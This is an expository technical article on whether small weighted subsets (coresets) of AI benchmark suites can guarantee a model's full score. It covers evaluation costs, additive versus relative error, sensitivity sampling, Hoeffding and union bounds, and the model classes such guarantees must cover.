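# Coresets of AI benchmarks: can a small weighted subset guarantee the full score?

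## What it means for a few questions to stand in for a whole benchmark

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. An evaluation suite is one or more benchmarks run as a unit. Developers use suites to compare models and to follow a model through training, and outside researchers use them to check developers' claims. A suite may hold thousands of questions, and every answer costs money, so many evaluators score a model on a small selection and use the result to estimate its score on the whole suite.

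In theoretical computer science, a coreset is a small weighted subset of a data set whose weighted total is provably close to the total over all the data, for every query in a class specified in advance. For a benchmark, the data are the questions and the queries are the models, so how useful the proof is depends on which models the class includes.

### How a suite is built and scored

An item is one question or task in a suite, scored for one model. Items vary widely in kind, even within one suite. The Intelligence Index, a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines nine evaluations in version 5.0.1. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one of them is HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard exam-style questions that its builders cleaned and refined from an older set with help from research communities. Another, FrontierCode 2.0, has 132 changes to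 real open-source software, which the coding company Cognition assembled with the projects' maintainers. A third, Terminal-Bench-Science, has 70 tasks drawn from scientists' research workflows.

Builders also remove items. CritPt, a physics benchmark, has 70 problems, but the index counts only 40 of them because seven frontier models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. For its own knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, the company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had already published, added new ones, and cut the total from 6,000 to 3,000. This filtering produces a smaller test that measures something different, so its score can't stand in for the full score. A model that solves all 30 of the discarded CritPt problems and half of the rest scores 71% on the full set and 50% on the hard subset.

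A benchmark suite includes the procedure for turning answers into scores as well as the questions. For multiple-choice questions, a short program extracts the chosen letter and compares it with the key. Coding and terminal tasks come with their own tests, and a Terminal-Bench task counts as solved only if every test passes. Free-form answers need a grader, which is often another language model. On GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks about long professional documents, the model GPT-5.6 Luna checks 1,275 criteria one at a time, and an attempt earns credit only if it meets every criterion for its task. Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, uses a different judge and supplies the documents in a different form, so Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

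The last step is averaging. If the evaluator runs each item three or five times, the item's score is the average over those runs, so it may be a fraction such as 0.4 instead of 0 or 1. The benchmark score is the average of the item scores, and the index is a weighted average of benchmark scores, with weights that the publisher picks. These weights make some items count far more than others. HLE-Diamond and the CritPt subset each make up 10% of the Intelligence Index, but HLE-Diamond has 1,000 items and the CritPt subset has 40, so one CritPt problem moves the index 25 times as far as one HLE-Diamond question. AA-Briefcase, a set of office tasks worth 15% of the index, instead produces a rating that rests largely on comparing one model's work with another's, as in chess. A coreset approximates a sum over items, but a rating of that kind is not a sum of one model's item scores.

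### Why evaluators run the same suite again, and what it costs

Researchers usually run a benchmark suite more than once. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes a researcher who wants to score every checkpoint of a training run (a saved copy of the model partway through) on dozens of benchmarks. Slow evaluation delays corrections to the training and uses computing power that could have gone into it. After training, the researcher runs the benchmarks again with different prompt formats, numbers of worked examples and sampling settings.

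The number of evaluation runs can get very large. Pythia, a family of 16 research models, has 154 checkpoints per model, or 2,464 in all. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites an earlier finding that evaluating checkpoints like these can cost more than pretraining the models. A commercial release can also need several runs. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists one release at five levels of reasoning effort, each with its own evaluation, and the index scores range from 38 to 50. When a suite's publisher changes the questions, as with AA-Omniscience, old and new scores are no longer comparable, so older models need to be run again.

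People often quote the cost of running HELM, a broad suite of language tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) puts one HELM evaluation at up to $9,337 in model access fees. The fees ranged from $85 for the cheapest commercial model to $10,926 for the most expensive, according to Hugging Face's summary of HELM's original accounts.

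Current costs are similar in size, though the suites are different. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) paid about $2,200 to run Claude Fable 5 through a single benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, more than for any model it had evaluated before. For a whole index, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that the model used 54.3 million output tokens, the word fragments developers use to bill for text. At the model's list price of $50 per million, the output cost about $2,700, not including input.

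Agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, can cost more per item to evaluate. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects prices for running each of three frontier models once over five agent benchmarks. A run of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software repairs, cost between $715 and $935, and a run of SWE-bench Multimodal cost $2,270 for the most expensive model. The paper adds that a development cycle may involve dozens of such runs. Two dozen at $715 would cost about $17,000, and a subset of 25 repairs would reduce that to under $900 if the chosen repairs cost as much as the average one.

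At the high end, Hugging Face estimates that one evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000 for nine models and nine benchmarks, with each task run once. Running each task eight times to measure how consistent the agents are would cost about $320,000.

Testing on a small subset saves the most for people who evaluate most often. Wu and colleagues name laboratories that monitor checkpoints, technical teams working for hospitals and lawyers, leaderboard operators, and safety and governance groups that pay commercial rates to test other companies' models.

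### The score matrix, the full score and two kinds of error

Write s(m, i) for the score of model m on item i, usually 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The list of a model's scores on all N items is its response vector. Stacking the response vectors of many models, one row per model and one column per item, gives the score matrix. A model's full score is the average of its row:

F(m) = (1/N) · [s(m, 1) + s(m, 2) + … + s(m, N)].

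If the publisher gives items unequal importance, a weighted average takes the place of the plain one, and little else changes.

A weighted subset is a selection C of items with a weight w(i) for each. It yields an estimate of the full score:

E(m) = (1/N) · [the sum of w(i) · s(m, i) over the items i in C].

Each chosen item's weight is the number of items in the suite that it represents. In the invented example below, a suite has eight items, and the subset consists of items 1, 5 and 7 with weights 4, 2 and 2.

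| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Full score | Estimate from items 1, 5 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 50% |

Suppose an evaluator has tested only models A, B and C. For these models, items 1 to 4 always succeed or fail together, as do items 5 and 6, and items 7 and 8. One item from each group, weighted by the size of the group, reproduces all three full scores exactly. The weights are necessary because a plain average over the three chosen items would wrongly give model A 33%. If a new model D solves only item 1, the pattern no longer holds, and an estimate that uses item 1 to represent its group is four times too high.

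That error can be measured in two ways. Additive error is the distance between the estimate and the full score in points, |E(m) − F(m)|, which is 37.5 points here. Relative error is that distance divided by the full score, which is 300% here. The two measures differ most when the full score is low, as it is for weak models and hard suites. A two-point miss is a relative error of 2.5% when the full score is 80%, but 50% when the full score is 4%. For a model that solves nothing, relative error has no meaning unless the estimate is also exactly zero. A claim that a subset is "within 2%" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of error.

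Real score matrices are large and incomplete. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ran 18 frontier models on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks, for a matrix of 1,106,964 entries. About 4% of the entries were missing, partly because some models were no longer available, and the researchers filled them with estimates, so even the "true" full scores can depend slightly on estimates. Their overall score weights each benchmark equally, regardless of its number of prompts, and they report relative error averaged over models. A mean relative error of 2% across 18 models could come from 17 perfect estimates and one that is off by 36%.

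### Three different promises

People who publish a benchmark subset may be promising any of three things, and the differences matter more than the similar wording suggests.

The weakest claim one can make for a subset is that it has predicted full scores well so far. In the usual procedure, as Bowyer and colleagues describe it, a researcher chooses the subset using the answers of source models, which are earlier models that have already taken the whole suite. The researcher then fits a formula to the same answers to predict the full score from the subset, and tests the subset and formula on other models whose full scores are known. Accurate predictions in this test are good evidence that the method will work for similar models, which is enough for many purposes, but they don't limit the error for the next model.

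The hard subset of CritPt shows how such a record can mislead. Someone who wanted the score on all 70 problems could assume that any new model will solve the discarded 30, as seven frontier models did. For a strong new model that may be nearly right. For a small model that solves 15 of the 30 and 4 of the other 40, the true score is 27% and the reconstruction gives 49%. (Artificial Analysis offers the subset as a harder test and makes no claim of this sort for it.)

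Random sampling with an error bar gives a different guarantee. The evaluator draws items at random with known probabilities and reports an interval around the estimated score. Wu and colleagues define 95% coverage to mean that if the whole draw were repeated many times for the same model, at least 95% of the intervals would contain that model's full score. Only the choice of questions is random, so the guarantee doesn't require the new model to resemble older ones. Their method uses the older models' answers only to narrow the interval. Their proof is asymptotic, so the stated coverage is approximate and becomes accurate as the number of sampled questions grows.

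This guarantee applies to one model at a time, and it assumes that the model's answers do not depend on which items were drawn. If an evaluator tests 100 models and each interval has a 5% chance of missing the model's full score, about five intervals will miss, and nobody can tell from the intervals which ones.

A coreset gives the strongest guarantee. It is one fixed subset whose error must stay below a stated bound for every response vector in a stated class, including those of models that nobody has tested yet. An error bar means only that most draws would work well for a given model, whereas a coreset is a single draw that works well for every model in the class. In the invented example, items 1, 5 and 7 with their weights are a coreset with zero error for the class made up of A, B and C, but they provide no useful guarantee for any class that includes D. A claim to have a coreset therefore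 means little unless its author names the class.

Much of the literature on language models uses "coreset" more loosely. Bowyer and colleagues say they mean any selected collection of questions, and they support theirs with past performance rather than a proof. Yao and colleagues also call their selection a coreset. Their algorithm picks prompts so that every prompt in the suite has a similar one in the subset, and a theorem guarantees that the total similarity is within a known factor of the best possible. The theorem does not bound the error in any model's score. Wu and colleagues, surveying methods that estimate a model's accuracy from a fraction of the questions, found only one earlier estimator with a guarantee that did not rest on assumptions about how models answer.

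All three promises concern agreement with the full score, and no theorem about subsets can establish whether that score measures ability or safety. Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A perfect coreset of those tasks would also have given that agent 38%. The full score also depends on the test conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes the capability that evaluators measure. Each limit produces its own response vector and full score, so a subset can at best reproduce the full score for the limit the evaluator used.

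## Sensitivity sampling and its guarantee for every query

Computer scientists developed coresets for problems such as clustering, where evaluating a huge number of candidate solutions on a huge data set takes too long. The usual way to build a coreset is sensitivity sampling, which draws items at random but favours those that could matter most to some candidate. It then weights the items to correct for their unequal chances of being drawn.

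*Universal ε-approximators for integrals* (Langberg and Schulman, 2010) introduced sensitivity. *A Unified Framework for Approximating and Clustering Data* (Feldman and Langberg, 2011) built a general method around it, and *Practical Coreset Constructions for Machine Learning* (Bachem, Lucic and Krause, 2017) explains the method with full proofs.

### Queries, costs and the strong coreset

A query q gives each item i a cost c(q, i), which may be any number from zero up. In clustering, the items are data points, a query is a set of cluster centres, and the cost is a point's distance to the nearest centre. For a benchmark, a query is a model, and one natural cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The total cost is then the model's number of errors:

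T(q) = c(q, 1) + c(q, 2) + … + c(q, N).

A subset C with weights w(i) gives the estimate

W(q) = the sum of w(i) · c(q, i) over the items i in C.

The weighted subset is a strong coreset with error ε for a class of queries Q if, for every q in Q,

|W(q) − T(q)| ≤ ε · T(q).

The error is relative, so with ε = 0.1 the estimate for a model with 10 errors must be between 9 and 11. The definition also allows counting right answers instead of errors, but this changes the guarantee. If the same model has 990 right answers, the estimate can be off by 99 instead of 1.

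Clustering researchers often want only the best set of centres, and a weak coreset is enough for that. Feldman and Langberg define a weak coreset as a subset for which any nearly optimal solution is also nearly optimal for the full data. A strong coreset gives this as well. Bachem and colleagues show that if ε is below 1/3, the best query on a strong coreset has an objective value on the full data of at most 1 + 3ε times the true minimum. An evaluator needs a strong coreset because the scores of mediocre models matter too.

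A strong coreset also remains valid if someone later narrows the class of queries, as Maalouf, Jubran and Feldman (2021) point out in *Introduction to Coresets* for optimization problems that gain new constraints.

### Why a uniform sample fails

Suppose a suite has 1,000 items and a model misses exactly one. An evaluator picks 100 items uniformly at random and gives each a weight of 10. Nine times out of ten, the sample leaves out the missed item and the estimate is zero errors. Otherwise the estimate is ten errors. The true number is one, so every such sample has a relative error far above 10%.

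Bachem and colleagues give the same example in clustering terms. All points but one lie at 0 on a line, the last lies at 1, and the query is a single centre at 0. The point at 1 then accounts for all of the clustering error, and a uniform sample must contain a fixed fraction of the data to have a fixed chance of including it. Their general bound for uniform sampling requires N/(ε²δ) draws to keep the chance of failure below δ, which is more than the N items in the data set.

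Uniform sampling can still keep the additive error small. The model's true error rate is 0.1%, so both possible estimates, 0% and 1%, are within one percentage point of it. Braverman, Feldman and Lang (2016), in *New Frameworks for Offline and Streaming Coreset Constructions*, note that researchers have known for decades how to get additive guarantees from uniform samples, even for many queries at once. Langberg and Schulman explain why those proofs don't work for relative error. The proofs divide the range of possible values into finitely many small intervals, which works for values between 0 and 1. A relative guarantee needs intervals whose ends differ by a fixed ratio, and it takes infinitely many of those to cover all the positive numbers.

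### Unequal chances and the weights that correct for them

Importance sampling lets the evaluator favour some items without biasing the estimate. The evaluator chooses a probability p(i) for each item, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and makes n independent draws. Each drawn copy of item i gets the weight 1/(n · p(i)), so an item with twice the chance of selection gets half the weight each time it is drawn. The same item can be drawn more than once, so the subset may contain fewer than n different items. A repeated item's weights are added together.

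To see that the estimate is unbiased, take one draw. It picks item i with probability p(i) and then adds c(q, i)/(n · p(i)) to the estimate. Its average contribution is

the sum over i of p(i) · c(q, i)/(n · p(i)) = T(q)/n,

because the probabilities cancel. With n draws the average is T(q). This holds for every query and for any choice of probabilities, provided that no item with a positive cost has probability zero.

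The choice of probabilities affects how much the estimate varies. For a single query, the best choice is p(i) = c(q, i)/T(q), which draws each item in proportion to its cost. Every draw then contributes T(q)/n, whichever item it picks, so the variance is zero and even one draw gives the right answer.

These probabilities can't be used in practice, because computing them requires the total that the evaluator wants to estimate. Probabilities that are perfect for one query can also be useless for another. In the example of the model with one error, the item it got wrong would get all the probability, so the estimate for any other model would depend on that item alone.

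### Sensitivity as the worst case over queries

Langberg and Schulman's solution is to give each item a chance that reflects the query to which it matters most. The sensitivity of item i is the largest share of the total that it accounts for under any query in the class:

σ(i) = the maximum over q in Q of c(q, i)/T(q),

leaving out queries whose total is zero. (If the class is infinite there may be no largest share, and the least upper bound takes its place.) The total sensitivity S is the sum of σ(i) over all the items, and sensitivity sampling uses the probabilities p(i) = σ(i)/S.

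The total sensitivity S is at least 1, because the shares under any one query add up to 1. It is at most N, because no share exceeds 1, and at most the number of queries in the class, because each query adds at most 1 to the sum. An S near 1 means that all the queries divide their totals among the items in much the same way, and an S near N means that almost every item dominates the total for some query.

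In an invented example, a suite has six items and the class contains three models. Model A misses item 1, B misses items 2 and 3, and C misses items 2 to 5.

| Item | Share of A's errors | Share of B's errors | Share of C's errors | Sensitivity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.1 |
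| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total sensitivity is 2.5, and dividing each item's sensitivity by 2.5 gives its sampling probability. Item 1 has the highest probability even though only one model misses it, because it is that model's only error.

With a single draw, the estimate of C's error count is 0 if the draw picks item 1, 1/0.2 = 5 if it picks item 2 or 3, and 1/0.1 = 10 if it picks item 4 or 5. The average is

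0.4 · 0 + 0.2 · 5 + 0.2 · 5 + 0.1 · 10 + 0.1 · 10 = 4,

which is C's true number of errors. No single draw gives 4, so the evaluator needs to take several. Suppose ten draws pick item 1 three times, item 2 three times, item 3 twice, and items 4 and 5 once each. Each copy of item 1 has a weight of 0.25, each copy of item 2 or 3 has 0.5, and items 4 and 5 have 1. The estimates are 0.75 errors for A, 2.5 for B and 4.5 for C, against true counts of 1, 2 and 4.

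Sensitivity sampling doesn't improve the estimate for every model. One way to compare methods is to divide the variance of a one-draw estimate by the square of the true total. If all six items are equally likely to be drawn, this ratio is 5 for A, 2 for B and 0.5 for C. With the sensitivity-based probabilities, it is 1.5 for A and B and 0.875 for C. The estimate for C gets worse, but the largest ratio in the class falls from 5 to 1.5.

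Item 6 has zero probability of being drawn because none of the three models misses it. If a fourth model misses only item 6, the estimate for that model will be zero errors, however many draws the evaluator makes. Adding the fourth model to the class before sampling would raise item 6's sensitivity to 1 and the total sensitivity to 3.5.

In most applications nobody can compute the exact maximum over the class. The method still works if we replace each σ(i) with an upper bound and let S be the sum of those bounds. Looser bounds make S larger, so more draws are needed. The loosest bound, a sensitivity of 1 for every item, makes S equal to N and reduces the method to uniform sampling. If a bound is too low for some query, as with item 6 and the fourth model, the guarantee no longer holds for that query.

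### How many draws one query needs

Sensitivity limits the error of a one-draw estimate. No item's cost exceeds σ(i) · T(q), so dividing the cost by p(i) = σ(i)/S gives at most S · T(q), or S times the true total. In the example, the largest possible estimate for C is 10 errors, which is 2.5 times the true 4.

To turn this into a number of draws, Bachem and colleagues rescale the costs. For a fixed query q, let

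g(i) = c(q, i)/(σ(i) · T(q)).

By the definition of sensitivity, g(i) lies between 0 and 1. Its expected value under the sampling probabilities is 1/S, and its average over the n drawn items is W(q)/(S · T(q)). The estimate W(q) is therefore within a relative error ε of T(q) exactly when the sample average is within ε/S of 1/S.

Hoeffding's inequality says how often an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 strays from its expected value. The probability that it is off by more than a is at most 2·exp(−2na²). With a = ε/S, the probability of failure is at most 2·exp(−2nε²/S²). This is no greater than δ if

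n ≥ (S²/(2ε²)) · ln(2/δ).

For the six-item example, with a relative error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 1,153 draws, so sampling is pointless for a suite this small. But the number of items doesn't appear in the formula, so a suite of 100,000 items whose class of models also had a total sensitivity of 2.5 would need the same number of draws.

Langberg and Schulman had instead proved that the variance of a one-draw estimate is at most (S − 1) · T(q)², which models A and B reach exactly in the example. Chebyshev's inequality then gives (S − 1)/(ε²δ) draws. This number grows in proportion to S rather than S², but it grows much faster as the allowed chance of failure δ shrinks. In the six-item example, it is 3,000 draws.

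### From one query to the whole class

The bound so far applies to one query chosen independently of the sample, but a strong coreset has to work for all the queries in the class at once.

If the class has a finite number K of queries, the evaluator can divide the permitted chance of failure among them. This is the union bound, and it replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2K/δ). The three models in the example then need 1,497 draws. A million queries with the same total sensitivity would need about 5,470, less than five times as many as a single query. Because the number of draws grows only logarithmically with K, it can remain manageable even for a very large finite class, as long as the total sensitivity stays small.

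Infinite classes need another way to measure variety. For yes-or-no costs, the standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of items on which the class produces every possible pattern of right and wrong. Pseudo-dimension extends this to costs of any size. It is the largest number d for which some d items, each with its own threshold, can be chosen so that every one of the 2^d patterns of costs above and below the thresholds occurs under some query. The coreset theorem applies this measure to the rescaled costs g. In the example, three models can't produce all four patterns on two items, so the pseudo-dimension of that class is 1.

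Bachem and colleagues' main theorem says that sensitivity sampling gives a strong coreset with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of draws is of the order of

(S²/ε²) · (d + log(1/δ)).

"Of the order of" hides a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

The proof reduces the infinite class of queries to a finite one. If two queries have nearly the same rescaled costs, the subset will have nearly the same relative error on both. So it is enough to check a finite list of queries, chosen so that every query in the class is close to one on the list. For a class of pseudo-dimension d, a list of roughly (1/ε)^d queries is enough. Applying the union bound to this list gives the theorem with an extra factor of log(1/ε) on d. To remove that factor, Bachem and colleagues use a result that Li and colleagues proved in 2001, which compares queries on finer and finer scales.

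Papers differ in how they define the dimension. Bachem and colleagues note that several earlier works, including Feldman and Langberg's, used a related measure that can be smaller, and that converting it to pseudo-dimension may add a logarithmic factor.

A strong coreset's guarantee also holds for queries in the class that someone chooses after seeing the subset. This matters when developers tune models against the subset.

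### A bound nearly proportional to S

The factor S² can make the theorem useless well before S reaches N. For 10,000 items with a total sensitivity of 100, S² alone is 10,000, and dividing by ε² makes the number of draws far larger than the suite.

The square comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that the rescaled costs lie between 0 and 1. Their average is 1/S, and the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 can't exceed its average, so their variance is at most 1/S. The number of draws needed should be roughly the variance divided by the square of the permitted deviation, or (1/S)/(ε/S)², which equals S/ε².

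Braverman, Feldman and Lang prove a bound of this kind for a whole class:

n ≥ (c · S/ε²) · (d · log S + log(1/δ)),

where c is a constant that they leave unspecified. They describe the earlier framework as quadratic in S and say that the improvement can make a theoretical result practical, especially when S is near the square root of the number of data points.

Tolochinsky and Feldman (2018), in *Generic Coreset for Scalable Learning of Monotonic Kernels*, restate the bound with c = 10. With natural logarithms, a total sensitivity of 10, a dimension of 5, a relative error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 145,000 draws. A sample of that size is much smaller than a data set of a billion points but larger than a benchmark of 10,000 items. The theorem shows that this many draws are enough, but a much smaller sample may work just as well.

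### Classes with small and large total sensitivity

The best-known class with a small total sensitivity comes from k-means clustering. A query is a set of k centres, and each point contributes its squared distance to the nearest centre. There are infinitely many queries, and a point's contribution has no upper limit because the centres can be arbitrarily far away, but its share of the total can still be small. If a point has 999 close neighbours, a query can make its contribution large only by putting every centre far from it, which makes the neighbours' contributions large too. The point's share is then about one thousandth. The shares for the whole group add up to about 1, and those for k such groups add up to about k. Outlying points can have larger shares, but their distances also raise the lowest total that any query can achieve, which limits the sum of their shares.

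Langberg and Schulman prove that the total sensitivity for k-means is at most 16(k + 1) + 4. For ten centres the bound is 180, regardless of the number of points in the data set. At S = 180, with the same 10% error and 5% chance of failure, the single-query formula from Hoeffding's inequality requires about 6 million draws, while the formula from the variance requires 358,000.

A rough solution to the clustering problem is enough to compute an upper bound on every point's sensitivity. Bachem and colleagues pick the first centre at random and each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre so far. They repeat this a few times, keep the best result, and compute the bounds from it.

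Small changes to the problem can remove the guarantee. Feldman and Langberg list several clustering problems that have no small coreset in the worst case, including fitting a pair of planes to points in three-dimensional space.

Langberg and Schulman give a simpler example with N points on a line. Each query is an interval, and a point contributes 1 if it lies inside the interval and 0 otherwise. The VC dimension of this class is only 2, because no interval can contain the first and third of three points without the second. But for every point, some interval contains only that point. Each point therefore has a sensitivity of 1, so the total sensitivity is N and no point can be left out, despite the low dimension.

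Tolochinsky and Feldman prove that if every item has a sensitivity of 1, the only coreset is the full set. In the simplest case, some query puts its whole cost on a single item, and a subset without that item estimates the cost as zero. They use this result to show that logistic regression, a standard method for classifying data, has data sets with no smaller coreset. They fix this by adding a penalty for large parameters to the cost. The penalty gives every point some cost under the extreme queries, so no single point can dominate the total. The size of the coreset then grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of points.

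Whether a benchmark is more like k-means or more like the intervals depends on which response vectors the class of models includes.

### Later results on simpler sampling and narrower classes

Uniform sampling can still work if the evaluator first groups the data. Braverman, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2022), in *The Power of Uniform Sampling for Coresets*, start from a rough clustering and divide the points around each centre into rings in which the farthest point is at most twice as far from the centre as the nearest. They sample uniformly within the rings that contribute most to the cost and summarize each group of remaining rings with two weighted points. For clustering with limits on group size, this produced the first coresets whose size doesn't depend on the number of data points.

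They avoided sensitivity sampling because it preserves the total weight of the points only on average, which is not enough when group sizes are limited. The six-item example has the same flaw. The weights of its ten draws add up to 5.25, although the suite has six items and five of them had a chance of selection. To estimate accuracy from that sample, an evaluator should calculate the error rate by dividing the estimated number of errors by six, the known number of items, rather than by the sum of the weights.

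Prabhu, Schwiegelshohn and Shyam (2026), in *Approximation Preserving Coresets*, ask why theoretical coreset sizes are so much larger than people seem to need in practice. In the worst case, a strong coreset for k-means in Euclidean space needs about (k/ε²) · min(√k, 1/ε²) points, ignoring logarithmic factors. Empirical studies often find that a number of points proportional to k preserves the k-means objective well. They attribute the gap to the requirement that a strong coreset work even for sets of centres that no sensible algorithm would produce.

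They therefore prove a bound for a finite list of K solutions. Sensitivity sampling preserves the cost of every solution on the list, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of draws is of the order of

(1/ε²) · (k · log(k/δ) + log K).

For k-means, S is roughly proportional to k, so the simple union bound would multiply log K by about k². Here log K is only added, so long lists require far fewer samples. The result relies on the structure of k-means and doesn't automatically extend to other objective functions.

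It also requires a list that doesn't depend on which points are sampled. This makes it hard to protect only the solution that an algorithm finds by running on the subset, an option Prabhu and colleagues describe as tempting. That solution depends on the sampled points, so the randomness of the sample can no longer easily guarantee that the solution's estimated cost is accurate.

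## Which models the guarantee would have to cover

Applying the sensitivity theorem to a benchmark means treating models as queries and their errors as losses. The number of items to draw then depends on the total sensitivity and on how varied the models' response vectors are. Both depend on which models the class includes, and nobody can list the response vectors of models that don't exist yet. An evaluator could assume nothing about these models, or could assume that they form a finite list, that their response vectors lie in a low-dimensional linear space, or that they follow a statistical model of ability and difficulty.

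### Every possible response vector

Without any assumption about the models, the class contains all 2^N patterns of right and wrong answers, so for each item it includes a model that misses only that item. Every item then has a sensitivity of 1, as with the points and intervals on a line. The total sensitivity is therefore N, and only the whole suite is a coreset.

N models, one for each item, are enough to produce this result. In the six-item example, a fourth model that misses only item 6 raised the total sensitivity from 2.5 to 3.5. Adding four more models, each missing a single, different item from items 2 to 5, raises it to 6, and every item then has the same sampling probability.

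Excluding near-perfect models lowers the total sensitivity, but the class is still too varied for the theorem to guarantee a small coreset. If the class contains all possible models that miss at least 100 of 1,000 items, no item can account for more than 1/100 of a model's errors, so the total sensitivity is at most 10. But on any 900 items, every pattern of right and wrong answers occurs for some model in the class, because a model can make its 100 required errors on the remaining items. The dimension in the theorem is therefore at least 900, so the theorem still requires far more draws than the suite has items.

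Additive error runs into a similar difficulty. Suppose an evaluator scores m of the N items, and two models give the same answers on all m. On the other items, one model gets everything right and the other gets everything wrong. Their full scores differ by (N − m)/N, but the evaluator has seen the same answers from both and must give them the same estimate. For at least one of the two models, the error is at least half the difference:

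error ≥ (N − m)/(2N).

For a suite of 1,000 items and a subset of 100, this is 0.45, or 45 points. Neither better weights nor a formula fitted to earlier models can reduce it, because the estimate still depends only on the m answers.

Choosing each item based on the earlier answers doesn't help either. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) proves a related result about comparing language models with as few calls as possible to a paid scorer. Two scorers can agree on every input an algorithm submits but differ on one that it skips and that counts towards the result. The algorithm then gets the same information from both, but the correct results differ, so it can't be exact for both. The proof applies even if the algorithm uses earlier scores to choose its next input. It assumes that the scores of different inputs are unrelated, and the paper notes that fewer calls could be enough if they were related.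 Similarly, a small benchmark subset can work for every model in a class only if there is some link between a model's answers on different items.

### A list of models fixed before the draw

Which two models cause the 45-point error depends on which 100 items are in the subset. If the models are fixed before the subset is drawn, a random subset is unlikely to produce a large error for any of them. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) studies this case, with a fixed table of scores for N items and M models. The only randomness is in the choice of subset, which is drawn uniformly without replacement.

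By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, a uniform sample of m items is large enough for a list of K models if

m ≥ ln(2K/δ)/(2ε²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the same draw then puts all K estimates within ε of the full scores. The evaluator needs no sensitivities, no unequal weights and no answers from earlier models. With δ = 5%, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Models on the list | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
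|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 738 | 4,612 |
| 100 | 415 | 1,659 | 10,368 |
| 10,000 | 645 | 2,580 | 16,125 |
| 1,000,000 | 876 | 3,501 | 21,881 |

Covering more models requires few extra items, but a more precise guarantee requires many. Guaranteeing the scores of 100 models to within two points takes about 10,400 items, more than most benchmarks contain.

The formula ignores the size of the suite, so it overstates the number of items needed when the sample is a large part of the suite. *Random Is Almost Enough?* includes a correction factor that falls to zero when the subset contains every item. Serfling's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for draws without replacement, reduces the number needed from 1,659 to about 910 for a suite of 2,000 items.

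Many published subsets have only about 100 items. For a random subset of that size, the formula guarantees an error of at most 14 points for a single model and 20 points for 100 models at once. Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious bound, but large errors do occur at this size. If 100 models each have a full score of 50% on a large suite, their scores on a random subset of 100 items will be off by more than 10 points for an average of three or four models.

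Carefully chosen subsets have done much better in practice. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZipBench*, chose 147 of the 10,042 items in HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They report a mean error of 1.2 points on models they had not used to choose the items. For 147 random items and 100 models, the formula guarantees only that the error is within 17 points. However, the 1.2 points is an average over the models tested, while the formula limits the error for every model on the list.

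The evaluator needs to know how many models will be on the list, but not their names or answers. The bound also requires that nobody builds or picks the models in response to the drawn items or to scores on those items. A laboratory that expects to test 10,000 checkpoints under these conditions can set K to 10,000. If developers tune a model against the subset, the bound no longer applies to that model. To cover every possible response vector, the evaluator would have to set K to 2^N. For an error of 5 points, the formula would then require about 139 draws for each item in the suite.

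### Response vectors in a small linear space

The finite-list formula treats the models as unrelated. If their errors have enough in common, one subset might cover an unlimited number of models. A model's error vector has one entry per item, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If every error vector in the class is a weighted sum of d fixed patterns, the vectors lie in a d-dimensional linear space. In the earlier eight-item example, models A, B and C treated items 1 to 4 alike, items 5 and 6 alike, and items 7 and 8 alike. Their error vectors are sums of three patterns, one for each group, so d is 3.

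The squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared entries. Because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the squared length of an error vector is simply the model's number of errors. This lets an evaluator use leverage scores, a standard tool for preserving squared lengths. The leverage score of item i is the largest share of the squared length that entry i can have for any vector v in the space:

ℓ(i) = the maximum over nonzero v of v(i)²/[v(1)² + … + v(N)²].

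*Scalable Learning of Item Response Theory Models* (Frick, Krivošija and Munteanu, 2024) uses the same definition for the rows of a data matrix. The leverage score of item i is its sensitivity when the cost is the squared entry. The leverage scores add up to d, so the total sensitivity doesn't grow with the number of items. In the eight-item example, items 1 to 4 each have a leverage score of 1/4, because every vector in the space has equal entries for those items. The other four items each have a score of 1/2, so the total is 3.

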